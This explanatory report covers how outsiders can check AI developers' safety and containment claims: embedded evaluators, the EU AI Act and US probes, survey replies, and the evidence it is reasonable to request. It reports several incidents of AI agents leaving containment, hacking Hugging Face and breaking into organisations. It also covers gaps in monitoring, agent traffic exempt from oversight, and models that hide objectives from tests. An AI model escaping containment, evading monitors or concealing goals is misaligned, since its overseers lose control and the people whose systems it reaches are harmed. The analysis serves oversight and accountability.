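Suppose one developer has 10 breaches, finds nine and publishes all nine. Another has 30, finds three and publishes one. Counting published breaches makes the first developer look nine times as dangerous as the second, although it had a third as many breaches.

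The actual number of incidents also depends on how much dangerous testing a developer does. A developer that runs no cyber evaluations may have fewer incidents than one that runs 100,000 a year, even if it knows less about its models, because it has fewer opportunities for a mishap.

Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it searched again and found an incident that had already happened. It also released a transcript and published its search method, which gives critics more to examine than Irregular's count of "several". A developer that keeps no transcripts, or never reads them, would have nothing to report. So if a vendor tells the procurement head that its agents have never had a containment incident, she should ask how many of its runs had a route to the outside, how it searched them, and whether the search could find a deliberately planted incident.

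## Outside reviewers given access inside a developer

In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside a developer with access to its code, documents and staff. They can find out whether the isolation described in a system card was switched on, what the code does, what the logs recorded, and the results of unpublished tests. With access to the logs, they can also repeat the developer's search of its runs for incidents. The procurement head has to trust the developer's account of that search because she can't repeat it herself.

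Two outsiders who worked at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 estimated that only about 75% to 94% of its internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate covers traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. A company in that position could truthfully write that it monitors its agents, and readers would have no reason to suspect that 6% to 25% of the traffic was exempt. Incident counts based on that monitoring would miss anything that happened in the exempt traffic.

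Outsiders can also see unpublished evidence without working inside the company, but then the developer selects what they see. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can be enough for reviewers to contradict a developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in a later Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

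### The pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers examined the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents for misbehaviour and found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff, that OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and that they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

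OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. The reviewers had agreed to these terms in advance. They said they had not meant the pilot to give the public a full view of the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*.

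OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement. It is also unclear from the statement whether the reviewers found weaknesses outside the production safeguards and, if so, whether OpenAI fixed them.

### Compared with a test before release

METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI a few weeks earlier by testing the model from outside, which is the more usual approach. It published the result on 26 June with a note about its independence (METR, 2026). The table compares the terms of the two reviews.

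| Term | Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before release | Pilot inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | METR used its own set of software tasks | The subject was OpenAI's internal monitoring; press reports do not say who proposed it |
| What the reviewers see | The final model and a "railfree" version, both through an API; the model's raw reasoning; a setup guide; OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff |
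| Who pays | METR says it takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access and tokens | The same policy at METR; press reports do not cover Redwood's costs |
| Who may publish | METR, once OpenAI's communications and legal team had approved the text | METR and Redwood, but only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| Who checks the repairs | The question hardly arises, because METR was measuring the model's abilities | OpenAI alone, when the summary appeared |

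The reviewers saw far more in the pilot, but they did not gain more freedom to publish. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not decide for themselves to reveal that a developer had redacted something. In their report on the Hugging Face intrusion, METR and Redwood could at least assure readers that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The row on payment also needs a qualification, because a reviewer that takes no fees can still depend on a developer for access. METR's *Featured Research* page rules out compensation, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't depend on any developer's fees. But a developer can refuse it access next time. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls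 in drafting, editing and redacting their Hugging Face report. That is unusually frank for a reviewer, and there is no reason to think that other evaluators feel less pressure.

METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. A week before the summary appeared, METR had proposed terms for such reviews, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The pilot did not meet the openness term, because the reviewers were not free to disclose the redactions.

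### Pledges and secrets

In September 2026, while METR and Redwood's summary was still unpublished, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising the same. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

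Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had still been seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations as late as 5 October. The article, which The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, says the companies feared evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

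The fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who has read one company's training code will still know it when visiting the next, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a large developer. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. One precaution under discussion was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work.

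But a redaction to protect a secret can also hide a risk. A company's training methods, for example, are commercially valuable and may also be why its model misbehaves. Readers cannot judge whether a redaction hides a risk, because they cannot see the deleted passage. The most useful safeguard is therefore probably to give reviewers the right to say that something was redacted and how much it affects the conclusions. This would reveal very little of what the developer wants to keep secret.

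### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported in September that the details were "still being worked out". Accenture and Anthropic expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, so Faculty's relationship with Anthropic is quite different from METR's.

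The arrangement with METR followed on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question as long as it does not reveal the deleted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

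METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. So when an Anthropic document mentions an "independent evaluator", whether the company can block publication of the findings depends on the evaluator's tier.

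By 5 November, METR had published reviews of two sections of the August risk report. Its list of publications included no separate report on what the six employees had found.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". This is less than Altman had pledged, and each agreement has different terms.

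Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

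METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards). METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The two also agreed in principle on a second, broader review of monitoring, which could let METR check the repairs from the summer if they can settle its scope.

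Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but an outsider who helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

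Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of a review team and choose which staff the team may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, but Apollo's own announcement confirms that OpenAI will select the staff. This restriction is serious because the employee who argued against a decision is often the person a reviewer most needs to meet, and the developer knows who that is and can exclude them.

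Staff must also feel free to answer reviewers' questions. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. He suspects a chilling effect on others, whether or not the dismissals were justified. All three researchers criticised the new agreements. One, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them much more.

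Mowshowitz still welcomes the four projects as a first step. His main complaint about their content is that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Anthropic had described this task in September, when it said embedded evaluators would verify whether a company was keeping its safety commitments.

### What a power to block does to the evidence

The right to publish affects how much a favourable review is worth. Suppose that a developer has a serious weakness and that each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing it. If the developer invites one reviewer, a favourable report appears 20% of the time. If it invites four who work independently and can block any report it dislikes, the chance of at least one favourable report is

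1 − (1 − 0.2)^4 ≈ 59%

Although these numbers are invented, a favourable report is generally weaker evidence when the developer could have picked it from several. OpenAI reduced this problem by naming its four assessors in advance. Readers will notice if one publishes nothing, though they will not know why unless that assessor is free to explain.

Changes a developer requests to a report are harder to detect than a decision to block it. A developer whose approval is required can leave every finding in place and still ask for a milder summary. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of those changes may have made the report more accurate, but outsiders can't tell which.

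### Reviews at more than one developer

Anthropic had undergone a similar review several months before the OpenAI pilot. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR published the results on 26 March 2026. The researcher worked inside the company with access to its internal systems, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's list of its work up to early November includes no such review at any other developer.

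These two reviews are strong evidence about the systems examined, because the reviewers found the weaknesses by working with the systems themselves. But the evidence goes out of date quickly. The pilot covered OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the visit. By the time the summary appeared three months later, the company had released GPT-6 Astra. The pilot also covered only the monitoring of OpenAI's own agents, so it provides little evidence about the browser agent that the insurance company might buy.

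The reviews are much weaker evidence about which developer is safer. METR reported new weaknesses at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but one researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic while two spent three weeks at OpenAI. The Anthropic review covered only part of the company's systems, and the visits were months apart. If the reviewers had listed more weaknesses at OpenAI, the extra researcher could have explained the difference.

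METR has come closer to a common review in a different exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. The same evaluator examined four developers at about the same time and for the same purpose. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's announcement, reposted as Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no editorial control over the public report but could decide which of their unpublished evidence it included. A company that approved more disclosures could look worse to the public than one that approved fewer. The exercise also relied on information the companies supplied, rather than on evaluators looking through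 the systems for themselves.

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but on different terms. Its six employees at Anthropic can see most of what the company's own risk teams see, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run. If METR reports more problems at Anthropic next year, its wider access there could be the only reason. A fair comparison would need the same reviewers to spend similar time on the same questions at each company, with the same right to publish. Reuters reported that another precaution under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, it would protect developers' secrets but also rule out the reviews that could best compare developers.

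## What outsiders have asked for and how developers have answered

METR and the other embedded evaluators see a developer's evidence by agreement. Legislators, regulators, customers and campaigners have also asked for it, and some of them can legally require it. Far more companies have answered the European Commission's legal demands than have answered any voluntary survey, but the public has not seen those answers.

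### Legal duties to test, publish and audit

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could do serious harm across the EU. Their developers must conduct and document adversarial tests. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026.

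Developers can be required to document a test without being required to publish it. The same article of the EU AI Act requires regulators to keep whatever they obtain confidential, including trade secrets, so an official in Brussels may read test records that the insurance company's procurement head will never see.

Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed it. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

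The code's safety and security chapter calls for outside evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. It exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers that searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Developers send the results to the Commission's AI Office. They publish only a summary, and only where that would help to assess or reduce the risk.

Three American states have also passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028.

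| Rule | What the developer must do | Who outside the company gets the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Conduct and document adversarial tests, report serious incidents | The regulator, in confidence |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions | The regulator; the public gets a summary at most |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments, report serious incidents | The public gets the summaries, with redactions allowed; the state gets the incident reports |
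| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | The public and the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | At least the auditor |

These rules concern very large harms. California, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could obey all the rules without ever publishing how often a hostile web page misleads its browser agent. The rules are more relevant to escapes, because the EU requires developers to address the risk of AI acting outside human control.

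### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers, a few weeks after the summer's hacking incidents became public. By October, according to Arab48, it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. It had not named them, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

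Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews report, identifies two of the recipients as OpenAI and Anthropic. It says the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and Claude's break-ins at three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how model use is monitored.

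The AI Office sent these requests because it considered the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. If those disclosures included the public incident reports, the regulator found even unusually detailed documents inadequate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports mostly described what the agents did, but a regulator also needs to know what each company's normal controls were.

It is unclear whether the Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute its scope. One likely difficulty is that a developer's duties depend partly on when a model went on the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. While the question remains open, a developer could argue that the Act does not cover its internal test runs, where the worst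 containment failures of 2026 happened.

### Questions from Washington

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI a six-page letter about the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions and wanted answers and internal records by 1 October.

Hawley objected to the limits of METR's report on the attack. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he complained that the reviewers could not question the internal model behind most of the attack, and that OpenAI had redacted many important details about it. He also wanted to know why OpenAI let the evaluations continue after noticing rogue behaviour. METR's report does not cover this, because METR did not investigate OpenAI's response.

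Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, instead asked for federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information that would let them assess OpenAI's models themselves. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to both senators by saying that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had published that report two weeks before the letters, so it was not a response to them. OpenAI does not appear to have published any answer to the 16 questions, although it may have replied to the subcommittee privately.

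The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has more power to compel an answer. It opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented immediately. The agency has not said whether it found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

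In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some of the companies' marketing materials. Together, these could be more useful to customers than another incident report, because investigators could compare what a company told buyers about its safeguards with what its own records showed at the time. But the FTC normally keeps such documents confidential while it investigates, so customers may learn the result only if the agency brings a case.

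### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

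The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to ensure the models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

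An auditor who checked whether controls were operating as intended would catch an important kind of failure, in which somebody forgot to switch a control on. The open internet connections in Irregular's test environments are an example.

The wording is much less useful for catching a badly designed control that works as intended. For example, METR and Redwood found that some of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was exempt from monitoring. If OpenAI had intended those exemptions, an auditor could have reported that the monitoring was operating as intended. The auditor would need permission to ask whether the exemptions were sensible, and the accord leaves that to each company's arrangement with its auditor.

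Two clean audits would also be hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained of a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

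The accord includes no commitment to publish the auditor's findings. The customer would learn that an audit took place, and perhaps that the company passed it.

### Customers and open letters

Corporate customers usually ask for evidence through a security questionnaire that a vendor completes before a sale. The answers normally go to one customer under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot measure how often vendors answer or compare what they tell different customers.

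After Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat advised security teams to ask every vendor how often attacks succeed on each surface and after repeated attempts. Anthropic had published both rates. OpenAI had published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and neither OpenAI nor Google had published results for repeated attempts or compared results with and without safeguards.

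A buyer who gets no answer from a developer can sometimes pay for an outside test. Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, ran its own test of GPT-5.2 and found that jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure. But an outside test like this can't measure a developer's internal sandbox, because customers have no access to it.

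Campaigners have used open letters to complain about missing or late documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting them. The letter can't have prompted the card, which Google had published months earlier, although earlier public criticism may have helped.

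OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. Although that may justify not repeating tests for dangerous capabilities, it is a poor reason to omit tests of prompt injection, since a less capable model with access to a mailbox can still be tricked into forwarding an email it shouldn't.

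### A survey of nine developers

The best public record of developers' answers to the same questions comes from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, partly using a 35-question survey that the institute emailed to nine developers in April. Five replied (56%). Five of eight had taken part in the previous edition (63%), according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

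The table gives their answers about outside testing before a model's release. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Z.ai is a Chinese developer.

| Developer | Outside testers it named | Who may publish the findings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US CAISI, UK AISI and several private organisations | Terms vary by tester; OpenAI has the final say on its system card, and some findings stay internal |
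| Anthropic | UK AISI, with a reference to its system cards for others | Testers, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also writes its own summary |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Google DeepMind, as a summary it controls |
| Meta | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Not stated |
| Z.ai | None | Not applicable |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | No reply | No reply |

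The length of a list of testers doesn't show how independent they were. OpenAI named only US CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, which suggests that it has such ties to the others. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payments don't depend on their conclusions. A tester's absence isn't always the developer's choice, either. OpenAI reported that METR had declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, mainly for lack of capacity.

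Some answers revealed facts missing from the model cards. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its final safety evaluations and its release. The changes may not have mattered, but a buyer reading the card would have assumed that the results described the released model. OpenAI said that outsiders had completed their tests of its model only after it had deployed the model broadly inside the company. Such tests can protect customers, but the company gets the results too late to act on them before using the model widely itself.

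OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring system ran across "all standard internal coding agent deployments". That is compatible with the exemptions that METR and Redwood later found, because "standard" and "coding" exclude some agents. But someone who read only the survey answer would probably have believed coverage was nearly complete. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

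The four companies that did not reply received grades between D− and F. These grades don't prove that the companies had something to hide, because the institute had less evidence about them and counts taking part in the survey as one of its 37 indicators. Replying did not guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai replied and scored 0.88 out of 4.3, only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which did not reply.

### How developers reply

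The replies range from detailed publication to none at all. The table gives one documented case of each kind.

| Kind of reply | Case | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anthropic gave attack success rates for Opus 4.6 by surface, number of attempts and safeguards | The arithmetic and the test conditions, but not the raw results |
| Later addition to a card | OpenAI added prompt injection results to its GPT-5.6 card in August 2026 | The results, once they appear |
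| Summary only | Google DeepMind publishes high-level summaries of outside tests | Very little |
| Confidential disclosure | OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes |
| Promise | Six companies agreed in the White House accord to work with an outside auditor | Whether they appoint one |
| Refusal with reasons | Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has a plan for controlling advanced AI but has not published it | Whether the reasons make sense |
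| Silence | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey | Nothing |

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official on the early private briefings, which let the regulator start asking questions before the news broke. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) confirms that the four companies were silent.

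OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if tests showed that a model was unacceptably risky. It did inform the Commission about the Hugging Face attack, but that voluntary disclosure is weak evidence that the company would disclose the next incident.

It can also be hard to tell whether a developer refused access or was never asked for it. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a Commission spokesperson avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. Anthropic had let UK AISI test the model, so it was willing to share it with at least one government.

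### The reasons for withholding results

Publishing attack results could help attackers. This is a strong argument against publishing working attacks, and Gray Swan accepted it when it withheld most of the successful attacks from its competition. But Anthropic published success rates as high as 78.6% without explaining how to reproduce the attacks. Success rates do help attackers by showing which surface is weakest, though attackers could probably find that out by trying. The argument can justify a delay while a developer repairs a particular fault, but it can't justify permanently withholding the number of attempts and the number that succeeded.

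Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding some documents than others. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that non-disclosure agreements cover pre-release results to protect confidential information. Details of a training method could help a rival, but the benefit of learning that 11 of 129 browser scenarios failed, a result Anthropic published about Opus 5, is much less obvious. Where the secret itself is relevant, a developer can show it to someone who won't publish it. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the monitors' reasoning, none of which was public, so that the institute could attack them more effectively.

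Z.ai said it did not publish its plan because the field is developing rapidly and many uncertainties remain. Test results raise a similar concern because they can be out of date within months, but a result published with its date and model version remains true of that version. Anthropic and OpenAI both have better ways of dealing with ageing results than not publishing them. Anthropic publishes results for each major model and warns readers when a stronger attacker means they can't be compared with earlier ones. OpenAI has attached a change log to a system card.

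A stronger version of this argument is that publishing the test makes it outdated sooner, because developers can train on the questions. UK AISI kept some of its sandbox tasks private for later use. That supports withholding the test items while publishing the scores and a description of the method.

The most sympathetic reason for withholding information is confidentiality towards customers and victims, since a company that an agent has broken into may not want its name in the press. But confidentiality rarely requires withholding the whole event. Readers can follow Anthropic's account of its three incidents, including the number of systems that ran the malicious package, without knowing which organisations were involved. A developer might still reasonably leave out some details that could identify a small customer.

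Sometimes the tester wants the findings kept private. OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators, including US CAISI and UK AISI for some of their government testing, prefer not to share their full findings publicly. Outsiders can't easily check whether a particular tester asked for this, and a government may have good reasons to do so when the subject is a cyberweapon. But UK AISI published its sandbox benchmark and a detailed report on its own agents' misconduct, so a developer can't assume that a government tester will object to publication. The developer can ask the tester and, if the results are withheld, state in its system card which of the two made that decision.

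## What proof it is reasonable to ask for

Developers have good reasons for withholding some evidence about containment, and outsiders sometimes ask for evidence that nobody could supply. A request is reasonable if it meets five conditions:

- It concerns a specific claim. The developer must know which product, boundary and attacker the question is about, and some possible result must count against the claim.
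- The developer can answer from data it already has or could collect cheaply.
- The answer gives attackers little help. Counts of successful attacks usually meet this condition, and working attacks don't.
- Somebody outside the developer can check the answer, though this need not be the public.
- The demand grows with the harm at stake. An agent that reads medical claims justifies more questions than one that summarises the news.

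The conditions can conflict, because an answer detailed enough to check may also help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, offers a solution. The developer leaves sensitive details out of its public report, gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report.

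### Why "prove it cannot escape" is a bad request

If a customer asks a vendor to prove that its agent cannot escape, the request is too vague because it doesn't specify a boundary. In Perplexity's sandbox test, no model left the virtual machine but four reached a blocked network address, so a vendor with that result could honestly answer either yes or no. The request also doesn't specify which model is trying to escape or with what budget.

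Nobody could verify a claim that an AI system cannot escape. A test with no escapes puts an upper bound on the escape rate only for attackers like those in the test, and a much stronger model may arrive two months later. Reading the code isn't enough either. OpenAI had complete access to its own infrastructure and still didn't know about the flaw that its agents used in July 2026.

Asking vendors to promise that a system is contained favours careless vendors, since careful ones will decline. It would be better to ask which routes out the vendor has closed, who has tried to get past those barriers, and what would happen if one failed.

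Some narrower negative claims are much easier to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. An inspector can check whether a particular cluster is connected to the internet on a particular day, although finding hidden routes still requires someone to act as an attacker.

### The audit gap

Some laws have a similar problem, according to Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary schemes. For each, they compared the access a verifier would need with the access that outside verifiers routinely get. Their scale has five levels, which start with observing a model's behaviour and reading its documentation and go up to full access to its internals and verification from within a state. If *A* is the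 level that the evidence presumes and *V* is the level available, there is an audit gap whenever

*V* < *A*

They rated the gap for Article 55 of the EU AI Act as one that special access arrangements could close. They rated California's SB 53 worse, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would take access that no outside verifier has at scale. Singapore's AI Verify scheme had the smallest gap, since it breaks broad principles down into specific tests.

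The gap matters most for claims that a model lacks some hidden property. A model that conceals an objective during testing can produce the same results as a model that never had one, so no number of behavioural tests can distinguish the two. A safety claim may be true and still be what Seth and Sankarapu call "fragile", meaning that outsiders can't reproduce the check or that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

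Their ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text. Evaluators' access has also improved since they wrote in May 2026, most obviously for METR at Anthropic, but access for one evaluator at one company does not make such access routine.

The gap is smaller for containment than the paper's title suggests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow claims, including specified kinds of robustness. Claims about whether an agent obeys a hostile web page or whether its traffic reaches a blocked address are narrow. A buyer can therefore avoid much of the problem by asking what the agent did and what it could reach, rather than what its goals are.

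Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model to test claims about hidden objectives. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of a property. They concede that such evidence could be fragile too, since a developer might train a model to satisfy the probe. They also think outsiders can currently run these checks securely only on models much smaller than the largest.

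### Three claims that evidence can support

The table divides the evidence for three containment claims according to who should receive it.

| Claim | What to publish | What only an auditor or regulator should get | What no test can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model resists injection on a named surface | Model version, safeguards, type of attacker, numbers of attempts and successes, false alarms | Working attacks, full logs, unused test items | The success rate of attacks that nobody has invented yet |
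| The sandbox blocks outside access | The boundary, the types of permitted connection, the models and budgets used to attack it, the faults found and repaired | Code, exact network settings, unrepaired faults, a list of runs that had an open connection | Proof that no unknown flaw exists or that a later model couldn't find one |
| Somebody would notice a failure | Share of activity monitored, planted incidents caught and missed, time until somebody stopped the agent | Detection rules, the details of any exemptions, transcripts of drills and real alerts | The detection rate for failures unlike any in the drills |

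One objection to publishing injection results is that developers will tune their models to the test. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret and that developers report how often new families of attack succeed. If a model blocks nearly every familiar attack but often fails against new ones, the developer has probably trained it too closely on the old test.

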